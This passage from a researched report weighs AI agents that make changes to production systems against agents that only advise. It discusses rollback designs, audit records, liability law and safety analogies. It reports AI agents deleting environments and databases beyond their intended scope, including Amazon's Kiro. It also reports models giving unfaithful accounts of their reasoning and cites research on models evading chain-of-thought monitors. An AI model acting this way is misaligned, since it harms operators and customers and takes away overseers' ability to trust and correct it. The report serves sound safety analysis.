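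The rates wouldn't predict accidents even for a company that used these small models, because the researchers designed most tasks around a hazard. The results are also less precise than 9,468 independent trials would give, because each engine had about a dozen independent tasks, and repeating a task with a different random seed gave the same result at least 94 per cent of the time. Many of the most useful figures, including those for original records, come from analyses that the researchers added after seeing the first results. No person independently checked the scoring program. Only three of the seven hypotheses that the researchers registered in advance passed, two of them largely because of how they had set up the tests.

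Findings about how database engines recover data should transfer much better. Once a PostgreSQL table has been deleted and the change committed, the table can be recovered only from a backup, whether a small model, a leading model or an engineer issued the command.

### How STRATUS retries a repair

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, made undoing part of the agent's method. One agent detects a failure, another diagnoses it, a third attempts the repair and a fourth undoes the attempt if it fails. STRATUS scores how badly the service is doing in a state $s$ by

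$$\mu(s) = w_1 A + w_2 V + w_3 L,$$

where $A$ is the number of alerts, $V$ the number of broken service promises, $L$ the number of unhealthy machines, and the weights are positive. A complete outage scores infinity. Each repair then goes as follows:

1. The repair agent records the state of the system.
2. It runs a plan of at most 20 commands.
3. It scores the system again. If the score is no higher than before, the changes can stay.
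4. If the score has risen, the undo agent reverses the commands, starting with the last.
5. If the fault remains, the repair agent tries another plan, up to nine more times.

STRATUS keeps an attempt only if it hasn't raised the score, and undoing an attempt returns the score to where it was. Repeated attempts therefore can't leave the service with a worse score than it started with. This guarantee assumes that only one agent changes the system at a time, that undoing a plan restores the earlier state exactly, and that no plan exceeds the limit on commands.

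STRATUS, an AI agent that undoes a failed repair before trying again, completed 9 of 13 repairs on the AIOpsLab benchmark using GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The next best agent completed 6. When Chen, Pan and colleagues allowed STRATUS only one attempt, it completed 2. When they let it retry without undoing the failed attempt, it completed 3. The test was small, but the difference between 3 and 9 suggests that failed repairs often leave a system harder to fix.

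STRATUS also solved 9 of 18 repair problems on ITBench, but in eight of them it only restarted programs, which is the weakness Clark and colleagues pointed out in that benchmark. Stronger models may depend less on second attempts, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 did slightly better on AIOpsLab with a basic agent. A company would still want to undo those models' failed repairs.

The guarantee covers only the score before and after each attempt, but customers are also affected in between. In one example from Chen, Pan and colleagues, the agent shuts a service down and installs a faulty version, which raises the score from 15 to 30 before the undo returns it to 15. STRATUS retried at least once on more than 80 per cent of the AIOpsLab problems, and at least five times on more than 30 per cent. The score also misses some kinds of harm. If a repair corrupts a few customers' balances without setting off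 an alert, STRATUS will count it as a success.

### Where the assumptions fail

The rule that only one agent writes at a time applies only to STRATUS's own agents, but in a real company, engineers, deployment tools and programs that add servers at busy times all change the same system. Suppose an engineer doubles the memory of the payment servers while STRATUS is trying a repair. If STRATUS then restores the servers' earlier settings, it may remove the extra memory. A burst of customers during a good repair could also raise the score and cause STRATUS to undo the repair. Chen, Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the design doesn't handle other agents making changes at the same time. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) proposes labeling every change with the task it belongs to, so that software can cancel one agent's work without touching another's.

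It is reasonable to assume that some settings in Kubernetes, software that runs programs across many machines, can be restored exactly, because Kubernetes keeps a written description of the state the system should be in. STRATUS refuses actions it cannot undo and makes some others reversible, for example by moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. But Chen, Pan and colleagues concede that their rules may miss some destructive commands, and that perfect undo is difficult when a change affects an application's own data or an outside service. *Tracking State Footprints* gives the example of a task that edits files, adds records to a database, changes settings and calls a web service. Each of these tracks versions in its own way, or not at all, so undoing the task may require restoring a snapshot in one place and taking a compensating action in another.

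Even a perfect snapshot doesn't help if other work already depends on the change. Suppose an agent sets the wrong price at noon and customers place 300 orders before anyone notices. Restoring the earlier snapshot corrects the price but erases the orders, so someone has to correct only the price and decide whether to honour the orders. *DART* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from tests of agents that use tools, and argues that a system needs an explicit rule for when a rollback is acceptable.

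The 20-command limit keeps plans short enough to check and reverse, but it doesn't limit the damage a single command can do, and the PocketOS agent did its damage with just one. The limit also doesn't ensure that a fault reappears before the agent checks the result, which was the problem with restarting the payment servers. A company therefore also has to limit how many servers or records each command can affect, and keep the means to undo the command for longer than a mistake is likely to go unnoticed.

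Zhao and colleagues found no controlled evidence from production for any audited system that can make changes. For now, a company that wants to know whether it could recover from an agent's mistakes has to test this itself.

### A recovery drill before the agent gets write access

The company should run the drill on a full copy of the live system, with the same arrangements for backup:

1. One engineer receives exactly the agent's credentials and tries to destroy as much as possible, including the backups. The engineer may also use any password or token found in places the agent can read.
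2. Another engineer, who didn't set up the backups, restores the service from the written runbook, without help from the agent or the provider.
3. Simulated customers keep placing orders between the last backup and the deletion, and the team counts how many are missing after the restoration.
4. The team compares the restored system with a record made beforehand, including its user accounts and permissions.
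5. The team repeats the exercise as if nobody had noticed the mistake for an hour, three days and a month.
6. Someone stops the agent halfway through an ordinary repair while an engineer changes a different setting. Undoing the repair must leave the engineer's change in place.

Before starting, the company should decide how long it can wait for the restoration and how many orders it can accept losing. If the last backup was at 2 am and the deletion happened at 11 pm, restoring only the backup would lose 21 hours of orders. Many databases can recover most of those orders by replaying a log of changes up to just before the mistake, but PostgreSQL doesn't archive that log by default.

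The drill can also expose surprises in a provider's tools before a real outage. Railway warns in its documentation that restoring a backup removes any newer ones, so an engineer who restores one that is too old could lose the right one. Replit says in its current documentation that a rollback leaves the database unchanged by default, and that restoring a live database is a separate procedure.

The earlier decision rule should also count restoration time as part of the loss that remains after recovery. At $1,000 a minute, a 24-hour restoration like DataTalks.Club's would cost $1.44 million, above the $1 million threshold in that example, while a half-hour restoration would cost $30,000. The same deletion could therefore be a reason to withhold authority at one company and an acceptable risk at another.

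Companies should repeat the drill when the agent gets new permissions or the system changes, and can automate part of it. After his accident, Grigorev set up a job that creates a new database from the latest backup every night, runs a simple query on it and keeps it as a spare. The query shows that the database opens and responds, but not that all the data is there. Comparing the number of records in each table with the number in the live system would catch more missing data.

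For an action that can't be reversed, such as sending a payment abroad, the company has to either prevent the agent from taking it alone or build in a delay. Delays don't suit every task. If a disk is 95 per cent full, moving files to a recycle folder on the same disk delays their deletion but frees no space. The agent could instead add storage or move the files elsewhere, and leave the permanent deletion to a person the next day.

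## Whether actions can be reconstructed and who answers for them

After the payment company has corrected a mistake, it still has to find out what happened and answer to its customers. Suppliers often describe their agents as "auditable", which can mean any of four things: the company has a log of what the agent did, it can repeat the run and get the same result, it has a true explanation of why the agent acted as it did, or a named person or body answers for the action. An agent can have an excellent log without meeting any of the other three conditions.

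| | Fixed script | Person advised by an AI | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | Whatever its author chose to record | The advice and the commands, but not what the person read or thought | Potentially every observation, model output and command |
| Repetition | Same result, given the same inputs and timing | Impossible, because the person remembers the first time | Often takes a different path |
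| Explanation | The code shows which rule applied | The person's own account, which may be wrong | The model's own account, which may be wrong |
| Who answers | The team that owns the script, if it still exists | The person who issued the command, and their employer | Whoever the company has named, which may be nobody |

An agent's actions can be easier to reconstruct than a person's because software can store everything the agent read and ran. An engineer who repairs a service at three in the morning may leave only a brief note, such as "rolled back, looks fine".

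People also explain their own decisions less reliably than we tend to assume when we compare them with machines. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson describe asking shoppers to choose among four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers favoured the pair on the far right, but none gave its position as a reason. An engineer who cites the memory curve as the reason for blaming a release may actually have blamed it because a release also caused the last outage.

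### Why a complete trace doesn't make a run repeatable

A language model writes its output piece by piece and usually picks each piece partly at random. Turning off this randomness doesn't guarantee the same output each time. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab set a model to always pick the most likely next piece, asked it the same question 1,000 times, and got 80 different answers.

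The researchers traced the differences between answers to how servers group requests into batches. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, and it affects the order in which the machine adds numbers. Because computers round as they go, a different order can change the last digits of a sum, which is enough to change the word the model picks when two are almost tied. When the researchers rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer mattered, all 1,000 answers were identical, though the model ran more slowly. A company that runs its own model could make the same change, but one that rents a model depends on its supplier to do so.

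In an agent, a small difference early on can change the next query, and therefore everything the agent sees afterwards. These differences build up over a run just as errors do. If each decision comes out the same 95 per cent of the time, the rate Trooskens and colleagues measured for single model calls, a run of 14 independent decisions would repeat

$$0.95^{14} \approx 0.49$$

of the time. Malik's figure for agent-run incidents at Microsoft is also about 50 per cent, although the two numbers come from different systems and the match may be a coincidence.

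By the time anyone investigates, the payment servers will also have different memory readings, and the release may be gone. Software can feed the recorded readings back to the agent, but if the agent requests something it didn't request the first time, the recording won't include it. The company would need a copy of the system as it was, and the same version of the model, which the supplier may have withdrawn.

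Repeating a run exactly is less useful than it sounds, though, because one matching run can't show how often the agent would make the same mistake. A company mostly needs to know that rate to prevent the mistake from happening again. If the agent rolls back the wrong release in 7 of 20 runs from the same starting point, the mistake wasn't a rare one, even though its true rate could be anywhere from about 15 to 59 per cent.

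### Stated reasons and actual ones

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act, but that text may leave out something that influenced the action. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had presumably influenced it, so an honest account should have mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 25 per cent of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent.

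Another Anthropic study from 2025, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, examined a model's internal signals while it added 36 and 59. One set of signals estimated the sum while another computed the last digit. When asked how it had added the numbers, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in school. It had probably learned to explain sums separately from learning to do them.

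These models are old, and a model can easily use a hint on a quiz question without writing anything down. Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025) that models had much more trouble hiding their aims when a task was hard enough that they had to work through it in writing. The reasoning behind a long diagnosis may therefore be more informative than the reasoning behind a quick choice. An account given afterwards, like the Replit agent's, deserves less weight. In the database study, one in five damaging trials left no usable account.

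A company can test the reason an agent gives for an action by changing the evidence the agent sees. Suppose the payment agent says it rolled back a release because memory use began to climb just after the release, but the support ticket also contained a colleague's remark that "it's always the release". The company runs the agent 20 times on a copy of the incident with the remark and 20 times without it. If the agent rolls back 18 times in the first set and 4 times in the second, the remark strongly influenced its decision, even though its explanation didn't mention it.

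For many purposes the company doesn't need to know the agent's real reason, because a reviewer can judge from the log whether the evidence available at the time justified the rollback. The real reason matters more for predicting what the agent will do next time, when the remark may appear without the evidence.

### The Cost Explorer dispute

In December 2025, AWS customers in one region lost access to Cost Explorer, a tool that shows their spending. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* summarises a Financial Times report based on four people familiar with the matter. According to that report, engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and it decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The interruption lasted 13 hours.

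Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The misconfiguration was in a role, a named set of permissions that a person or program can take on, and Amazon argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. It called the event extremely limited and said no customer had contacted it about the interruption. CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* adds that the region was one of two in mainland China, and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts. But according to Amazon's statement, quoted by Engadget, the employee involved had "broader permissions than expected".

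In its published reply, Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro chose the deletion. The Financial Times account covers what the agent decided and Amazon's covers why nothing stopped it, so both could be true. If they are, the outage required both the agent's choice and its broad role, because a narrower role would have blocked the deletion and a smaller change would have done no harm even with the broad role.

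Some invented numbers show why it still matters how much each cause contributed. Let $N$ be the number of changes a year, $r$ the share made with permissions that are too broad, and $d$ the chance that whoever makes such a change wrongly decides to delete the environment. The expected number of outages is

$$N \times r \times d.$$

If 10,000 changes are made each year, 1 per cent of them with excessive permissions, an agent that wrongly deletes something once in 200 changes would cause an outage every two years on average. Engineers who do so once in 5,000 changes would cause one every 50 years. Amazon would be right that anyone could have caused the outage and that fixing the permissions would prevent it, but its critics would also be right that using the agent had made it 25 times as likely.

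Four kinds of record would help to separate the explanations:

| Record | Points to the agent's choice | Points to people or access controls |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer's request | Asked for a small change | Asked for the environment to be rebuilt |
| Approval prompts | The prompt hid the deletion, or none appeared although the engineer had left prompts on | The engineer approved a clear description, or had turned prompts off |
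| History of the role | The role was as intended and this work needed it | Someone had widened it by mistake |
| Repeated runs on a copy | The agent often deletes, and engineers given the same task rarely do | Engineers delete about as often |

The answers could be mixed. Kiro might have deleted the environment unprompted using a role that someone had widened by mistake.

None of these records is public. According to The Decoder, the Financial Times reported that Amazon posted an internal review of the outage. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) lists AI as the main cause, but this adds no evidence because software assigned the label and the entry's description gives both accounts.

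A later episode shows why it matters who can edit the record. In March 2026 Amazon's retail business called engineers to a meeting about a series of outages. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) reports that the briefing note listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. Somebody deleted the reference before the meeting, according to a CNBC report cited by Fortune. Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved AI and that AI didn't cause it. The deletion may have corrected a mistake or removed something embarrassing, and outsiders could judge which if Amazon published both versions and the reason for the change.

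### Blame for the person who clicked "approve"

When a system fails, a person who had little real control over it can absorb the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish named this after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Much of the blame fell on the operators, although a valve had stuck open and the control room light showed only that it had received the signal to close.

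An approval step can easily put an engineer in the same position. Suppose the payment engineer has approved 49 harmless commands and then approves a fiftieth that deletes a table. The log records the engineer's name and the time of the approval, so anyone looking for the person responsible will quickly find the engineer. But it may not show that the prompt was a single line of code, or that the engineer had been answering similar prompts all night. Habitual approval is so common that replacing the engineer would probably change little.

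How much blame the engineer deserves depends on how much control the approval step gave them. They needed to see what the command would affect, have time to check it and know enough about the system to judge it. They also had to be free to refuse without getting into trouble for prolonging the outage. If any of these was missing, more of the responsibility belongs to whoever designed the prompt, set the workload or gave the agent permission to delete tables.

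This argument can go too far, because an engineer who turns off required prompts to finish early has made a real choice and should answer for it. "User error" in Amazon's statement could describe such a choice, or someone unknowingly taking on a badly configured role. Amazon's remedies, which included mandatory peer review for production access, did at least change the system. The plan to have senior engineers sign off AI-assisted changes could work well if each of them gets a few changes a week with the evidence attached, but at forty a day it would mainly shift blame to more senior people.

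### What the law requires, and of which systems

The European Union's AI Act has rules on logging and human oversight, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. The main ones are these:

- Article 12 requires a system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and monitor how the system works, according to the text at artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*. For most systems the Act doesn't specify which data to record, as the appliedAI Institute points out.
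- Article 14 requires suppliers to design a system so that people can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override it and stop it.
- Article 19 requires suppliers to keep the logs they control for at least six months.
- Article 26 places a similar duty on the organisations that use the system. They must also give oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", in the words of the European Commission's *Article 26*, and support them.

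None of this applies yet. The rules were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them without changing these four articles. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Systems already in use before the relevant date are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly. Replacing an agent's model might count as such a change, so deploying early may not exempt a company permanently.

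Most agents that operate computer systems will probably fall outside the high-risk rules. In infrastructure, a system is high-risk only if it is a "safety component". The amended Act excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of tasks such as performance optimisation or service efficiency, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a government must also have designated the organisation using the system as a critical entity. The *Spotlight* summarises the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which are not binding and predate the amendment.

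Keeping a person in charge doesn't always exempt a system from the rules for high-risk AI. In the European Commission's draft examples, a tool that warns an electricity control room of a coming outage is not high-risk, partly because it doesn't act by itself and a false warning causes no outage. But a tool that detects anomalies to support decisions about critical functions, such as shutting down part of the grid, is classed as high-risk in the same draft.

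California's law is much broader in scope but requires much less. AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, added section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code, which bars defendants who developed, modified or used AI from arguing in their defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". They can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, or show that someone else was at fault. Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". The law doesn't require logs or human oversight, and plaintiffs still have to establish a ground for liability.

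| System | EU high-risk rules, once they apply | California's rule, if someone sues there |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed restart script | No, if people wrote all its rules | Probably not, since it infers nothing |
| AI that controls fire alarms in a critical entity's cloud centre | Yes | Yes |
| Agent that manages support tickets or optimises a network | No, under the draft guidelines | Yes |
| Agent that rolls back payment releases | Almost certainly not | Yes |
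| Agent that screens job applicants | Generally yes | Yes |

If the payment agent charges customers twice and they sue in California, the company can't defend itself by saying the agent acted on its own. It could blame the supplier, and the supplier could reply that the company's engineer approved the action. The engineer could therefore still become a moral crumple zone. Both sides would need records to support their claims. In the Cost Explorer dispute, Amazon built the agent, employed the engineer and managed the access controls, so it had no outside supplier to blame and answers to its customers whichever explanation is right.

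### What a sufficient record contains

The payment company needs much the same record whether or not a law requires it. For each run, it should keep:

- the request or alert that started the work, and who or what issued it;
- the versions of the model, instructions and tools, and the settings;
- the permissions in force, with the name of the person who granted them and the date;
- the data the agent received, in the form it received them;
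- every command with its exact target and result, including commands that a check blocked;
- for each approval, what the screen showed, who answered, what they decided and how long they took;
- the state of the system before and after, measured by software the agent doesn't control;
- the people who answer for the agent, for its permissions and for the approval step.

The agent's written reasoning is worth keeping too, labelled as the agent's own account. Some suppliers return only a summary of it, and those summaries should be labelled as such.

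The last item on the list is the easiest to get wrong. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that companies point to an organisation chart as proof of human oversight when they need a named reviewer, limits on that person's authority, a list of events that require them to step in, and a way to escalate problems. The payment company could make the head of payments answerable for letting the agent roll back releases at all, and the on-call engineer answerable for an approval only if the evidence was on the screen. If the head of payments leaves, the agent should lose its permission to make changes until a successor accepts that responsibility.

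The agent also needs its own account on each system. If it uses an engineer's login, its commands will be logged as the engineer's, and nobody may be able to tell which of them deleted a table. The log has to be kept where neither the agent nor the people under investigation can alter it, with corrections added alongside the original text. Because the log will contain customers' details and perhaps passwords, the company should mask what it can and restrict who may read the rest.

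Keeping the record for six months may not be enough. A repair that corrupts a few balances might not be noticed until the annual audit, and customers can sue years later. The company can store full traces for, say, a year, and keep the commands, permissions and approvals for as long as a customer could still sue. It can test the record by asking an engineer who wasn't involved in an old incident to work out from the record alone what the agent changed, what information it had at the time and who had allowed the change.

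## Whether acting has turned out better than advising

Good records let a company judge individual repairs, but researchers have to compare similar incidents handled both ways to learn whether agents that act do better than agents that advise. Hardly anyone has published such a comparison for language-model agents.

Zhao and colleagues searched the literature up to August 2026, and only two of the 22 systems they audited make changes. None is an agent with an approval step. They grade the evidence for each system from E0 to E4:

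| Grade | What the researchers did | What remains unknown | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| E0 | Proposed a design | Whether it works | Excluded from the audit |
| E1 | Tested it on a benchmark or with artificial faults | How it handles faults that arise naturally | STRATUS |
| E2 | Replayed real incidents from the past | How it does without hindsight | RCACopilot's diagnoses |
| E3 | Put it into use, or had engineers try it | Whether services recover any better | Nissist |
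| E4 | Compared recovery and harm in production | Whether the result holds elsewhere | Narya |

Twelve of the 22 systems reached E3, mostly for advice or investigation. None reached E4, whether they act or advise. The audit therefore suggests that more people have tried advice, but gives no reason to think it works better.

### Narya's experiments on live servers

The one E4 result that Zhao and colleagues found predates today's agents and involves no language model. *Predictive and Adaptive Failure Mitigation to Avert Production Cloud VM Interruptions* (Levy, Yao and colleagues, 2020) describes Narya, a system that had by then been running in Microsoft's cloud for 15 months. It protects virtual machines, the simulated computers that customers rent on Microsoft's physical servers. When Narya predicts that a server will fail, it chooses whether to move the customers' machines to another server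 while they run, stop placing new machines on the suspect server, restart that server's operating system, or do nothing.

Narya finds the best response by experiment:

1. Software assigns each suspect server to one of the competing responses at random. If the same warning recurs on that server, it gets the same response again.
2. Narya counts interruptions to customers' machines, including any on the servers that received them. It starts counting when it makes the decision, so a slow response can't look better by leaving out early interruptions.
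3. When one response proves significantly better, Narya adopts it everywhere. If interruptions later rise, it tests the alternatives again.

Some experiments instead shifted gradually towards the response that was doing better, while still trying the others now and then.

In nine experiments in March 2020, Narya reduced interruptions from the hardware failures it targeted by an estimated 26 per cent compared with Microsoft's earlier fixed plan. Always choosing the best response would have reduced them by 35 per cent.

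The team was surprised that a response could do little good even when the prediction behind it was right. After one kind of disk error, 85 per cent of servers failed within a week, so moving customers away looked clearly better than doing nothing. At first it made little difference, because many servers failed too quickly or had disks too damaged for the move to work. The data showed a benefit, of about 28 per cent, only after several months. In another experiment, Narya tried to restart 51 servers in a way that preserves customers' machines, and every attempt failed.

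Narya is good evidence that software can act safely on live systems when the actions are few and well understood. It was wrong about one in five of the servers it marked, but moving customers off a healthy server usually causes only a brief pause, and Narya limits how many servers it can close to new customers at once. The comparison with the earlier plan shows that choosing among approved actions by experiment can work better than following a fixed script. It doesn't show whether acting works better than advising, because the earlier plan was also automatic.

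Narya's successor has been in use since 2024 and has cut reboots by a further 36 per cent or more, according to Ozturk, Boyd and colleagues in *Azure’s shift-left solution for preventing workload downtime*. It moves customers' machines where it can, and otherwise tells customers to move them before a deadline. Comparing the two groups of machines would be misleading, because those that can't be moved automatically may be more likely to fail for other reasons.

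### What incident records can and can't show

Public records of accidents seem to favour keeping a person involved. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collects 487 records made public between 2022 and 2026. Some describe accidents or attacks, and others describe weaknesses that researchers demonstrated without hurting anyone. Among the 336 records in which a generative AI system acted, somebody suffered harm in 8 per cent of those about approval-gated systems and 54 per cent of those about fully autonomous ones.

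The gap mostly disappears when the records are separated by how they became public:

| Kind of record | Approval-gated, with harm | Fully autonomous, with harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks and failures in real use | 2 of 2 | 30 of 33 |
| Vulnerability reports and research demonstrations | 0 of 23 | 2 of 26 |
| All records | 2 of 25 (8%) | 32 of 59 (54%) |

Nearly all the approval-gated records come from people who found a weakness and reported it, which seldom involves harm. More than half of the fully autonomous records come from real use, where people mostly report things that went wrong. When Kumar and colleagues gave each group in the full catalogue the same mix of records, the shares became 41 and 45 per cent. Even these figures mean little, because so few approval-gated records come from real use.

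A larger problem is that nobody knows how many runs caused no harm. Suppose the two records of harm from approval-gated systems came from a million runs, and the 32 from fully autonomous systems came from 100 million. The autonomous systems would have caused harm about a sixth as often. If both groups had made a million runs, the autonomous systems would have caused harm 16 times as often. The registry doesn't show which case is closer to the truth. It also contains few cases in which an approval step worked, because companies rarely announce that an engineer refused a bad command.

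In 36 records a person acted on an AI's output, and 31 of them (86 per cent) involved harm. That share is higher than for full autonomy, probably not because advice is more dangerous but because a person following bad advice becomes news only when it ends badly, whereas a researcher can demonstrate a flaw in an agent without harming anyone.

The authors work for a company that sells security products for agents, and the largest group of records came from a single research site. The registry is still useful for writing tests. It contains 92 failures that involved no attacker, 87 of them harmful. All 1,054 cases in InjecAgent, a benchmark for agent security, involve instructions planted by an attacker, so a company that relied on that benchmark would not test whether its agent deletes something by mistake during ordinary work.

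Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, studied 695 harmful incidents from two other public databases. They classed 453 as low autonomy, meaning that a person took part at each step, and 242 as high autonomy, meaning that the agent led the work. All 12 kinds of failure they identified occurred at both levels, but some made up a much larger share of one group:

| Failure | Low autonomy (453) | High autonomy (242) |
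|---|---|---|
| People saw the problem but had no time to stop it | 6 (1%) | 54 (22%) |
| Nobody noticed the error before it affected other work or people | 114 (25%) | 38 (16%) |
| The system went beyond what the user had delegated | 170 (38%) | 91 (38%) |
| Those affected couldn't undo the harm or get a remedy | 22 (5%) | 20 (8%) |

Wang and colleagues draw no conclusions from the size of these differences, because the databases contain only reported cases. The first row fits how agents work, since an agent can finish an action before anyone reacts. Advice can also spread errors, as the second row illustrates. Deloitte sold an Australian government department a A$440,000 report containing references that an AI had invented, and an academic discovered them only after publication. In a case where the AI acted, an Australian telecommunications company's incident bot kept sending technicians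 out by mistake while staff tried to stop it.

The taxonomy is little help in judging approval steps, because it classifies an agent whose user approves its proposals as high autonomy, in the same group as agents with bounded autonomy. Also, many of the low-autonomy incidents involve companion chatbots or false statements about people, which have little to do with advising an engineer.

### Warnings and automatic recovery in fighter aircraft

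Aviation is a closer comparison, because the US Air Force tried warning its pilots before it let software take over. Fighter pilots sometimes fly undamaged aircraft into the ground after becoming disoriented or losing consciousness in a hard turn. Edwards Air Force Base reports 34 such accidents in F-16s between 1992 and 2004, with 24 deaths.

Engineers fitted F-16s with six different warning systems, but Amy Burns, who managed the Air Force's research on preventing collisions, told Air Force Magazine that the accident rate per flight hour hadn't changed. An unconscious pilot can't respond to a warning. Other pilots found that the warnings came too early and began to ignore them or switch them off.

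The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS), which entered service in 2014, flies the recovery itself. It continually calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it pulled up now and compares it with a digital map of the ground. When only 0.25 to 0.8 seconds remain to react, it rolls the wings level, pulls up at five times the force of gravity and then returns control to the pilot. Tests had shown that pilots don't want to come closer than about 1.5 seconds from impact, so a pilot who is awake and aware of the ground will normally have pulled up already. Pilots can also disable the system.

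Shapiro reports in *Point of Recovery* that the Air Force tested 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 flights without a failure. The designers' requirements were, in order of priority, to do no harm, not to interfere with the pilot, and to prevent collisions. That order addressed the main complaint about the warnings.

Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. The company helped develop the system, and a list of successes leaves out any crashes it failed to prevent. But these claims are easier to believe than most, because the system waits until a pilot almost certainly couldn't recover the aircraft alone. In two cases described by Popular Science, the pilots had passed out and regained consciousness while the aircraft was already pulling up.

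The evidence on the warnings is weaker than it sounds, because a steady accident rate might hide some benefit if pilots were flying more dangerous missions over the same years. A stronger test would compare accidents per flight hour in similar aircraft with and without Auto-GCAS. The programme had stalled in the 1990s, and when Colonel Pete Mapes reviewed it in 2003, he found that the earlier study "did not have denominators and was not usable". After adding flying hours, he could show that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft happened because pilots reacted too slowly or were incapacitated. The incident registry also lacks a denominator and needs one.

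### Collision instructions in airliners

If two aircraft are on course to collide, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) can tell one airline crew to climb and the other to descend. It assumes that pilots begin to respond within five seconds. Kuchar and Drumm reported in *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (2007) that pilots near Boston met the system's assumptions in 13 per cent of cases. In 63 per cent they moved in the right direction but too slowly or too gently, and in 24 per cent they moved the opposite way. Some of those pilots had probably seen the other aircraft and judged that they could ignore the instruction.

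Ignoring an instruction from TCAS, the collision-avoidance system on aircraft, can be fatal. Over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002, one crew received a TCAS instruction to climb while an air traffic controller told them to descend. They followed the controller, the other crew followed their own TCAS instruction to descend, and the collision killed 71 people.

Pilots sometimes respond late to instructions from TCAS, the collision-avoidance system, or move the aircraft in the wrong direction. This is evidence that people carry out even simple instructions imperfectly. Since 2009 Airbus has offered an autopilot mode that flies the TCAS instruction itself, which should remove most of these errors. It is much harder to show that the mode prevents collisions, because airliners equipped with TCAS collide too rarely to compare those that have the mode with those that don't.

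### Randomised trials of insulin pumps

Trials in diabetes come closest to a fair test. People with type 1 diabetes need insulin, but too much can lower their blood sugar dangerously, often while they sleep. Many wear a pump that delivers insulin and a sensor that can sound an alarm when their blood sugar is low.

Bergenstal, Klonoff and colleagues (2013), in *Threshold-Based Insulin-Pump Interruption for Reduction of Hypoglycemia*, randomly assigned 247 people to use an insulin pump and glucose sensor with or without an automatic stop. The automatic stop could halt insulin for up to two hours if the sensor reading fell to a set level. Over three months, people with the automatic stop had 1.5 episodes of low blood sugar a week at night, compared with 2.2 in the other group. A measure combining the depth and length of the episodes was 37.5 per cent lower. Long-term average blood sugar changed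 by about the same amount in both groups, so the stops apparently didn't harm people by leaving them with too little insulin. All four people who had a severe episode were in the group without the automatic stop.

Both groups had the same kind of information, and the extra action was simple enough for any patient to take. The difference therefore probably came from the pump acting while the person slept or didn't respond. The trial included only people who had already had low blood sugar at night, so others might benefit less.

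*Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes* (2019), by Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues, reports a later test of a much more active system. The trial assigned 112 people to a pump that adjusted insulin automatically and 56 to a pump and sensor they managed themselves. Time in the target blood sugar range rose from 61 to 71 per cent with the automatic system and stayed at 59 per cent in the other group. After adjustment, the difference was 11 percentage points, or about two and a half hours a day. No one in either group had severe low blood sugar, but one person using the automatic system developed ketoacidosis, a dangerous result of having too little insulin.

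The second trial is weaker evidence about the effect of acting itself, because the people managing their own pumps didn't receive the automatic system's decisions as advice. The benefit may come partly from better decisions and partly from carrying them out at once. Users of the automatic system also still had to tell the pump about meals. In operations, a company would have the same trouble separating the two effects if it compared a new agent that acts with an old one that advises.

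### Why agents are harder to judge

The aircraft and pump systems act on quantities they can measure directly, such as the time left to pull up or the glucose level. They have only a few possible actions, all with well-known effects. Engineers can test the same recovery hundreds of times, and a sensor soon shows whether it worked. An agent repairing a payment service may have to infer the cause from incomplete logs, choose among dozens of commands, and act on a system that changed last week, and response times may look normal even when customers' balances are wrong.

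Some operational tasks resemble these cases. Suppose a disk is 95 per cent full and filling by 1 per cent an hour, and an engineer normally responds within 20 minutes. The agent has five hours, so it can ask for help first and add storage only if half an hour remains and nobody has answered. Like Auto-GCAS, it would leave the decision to a person while there was still time for the person to make it. This works because the agent can calculate the deadline and adding storage rarely does harm. A payment rollback lacks both advantages if the agent can't tell when the damage will become permanent or whether the release has already converted customers' data, in which case rolling back could do harm.

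### The trial that operations still needs

The insulin trials suggest how to separate the value of acting from the value of a good diagnosis. One agent should investigate every incident and record its diagnosis and proposed repair. Only then should software randomly choose what happens next:

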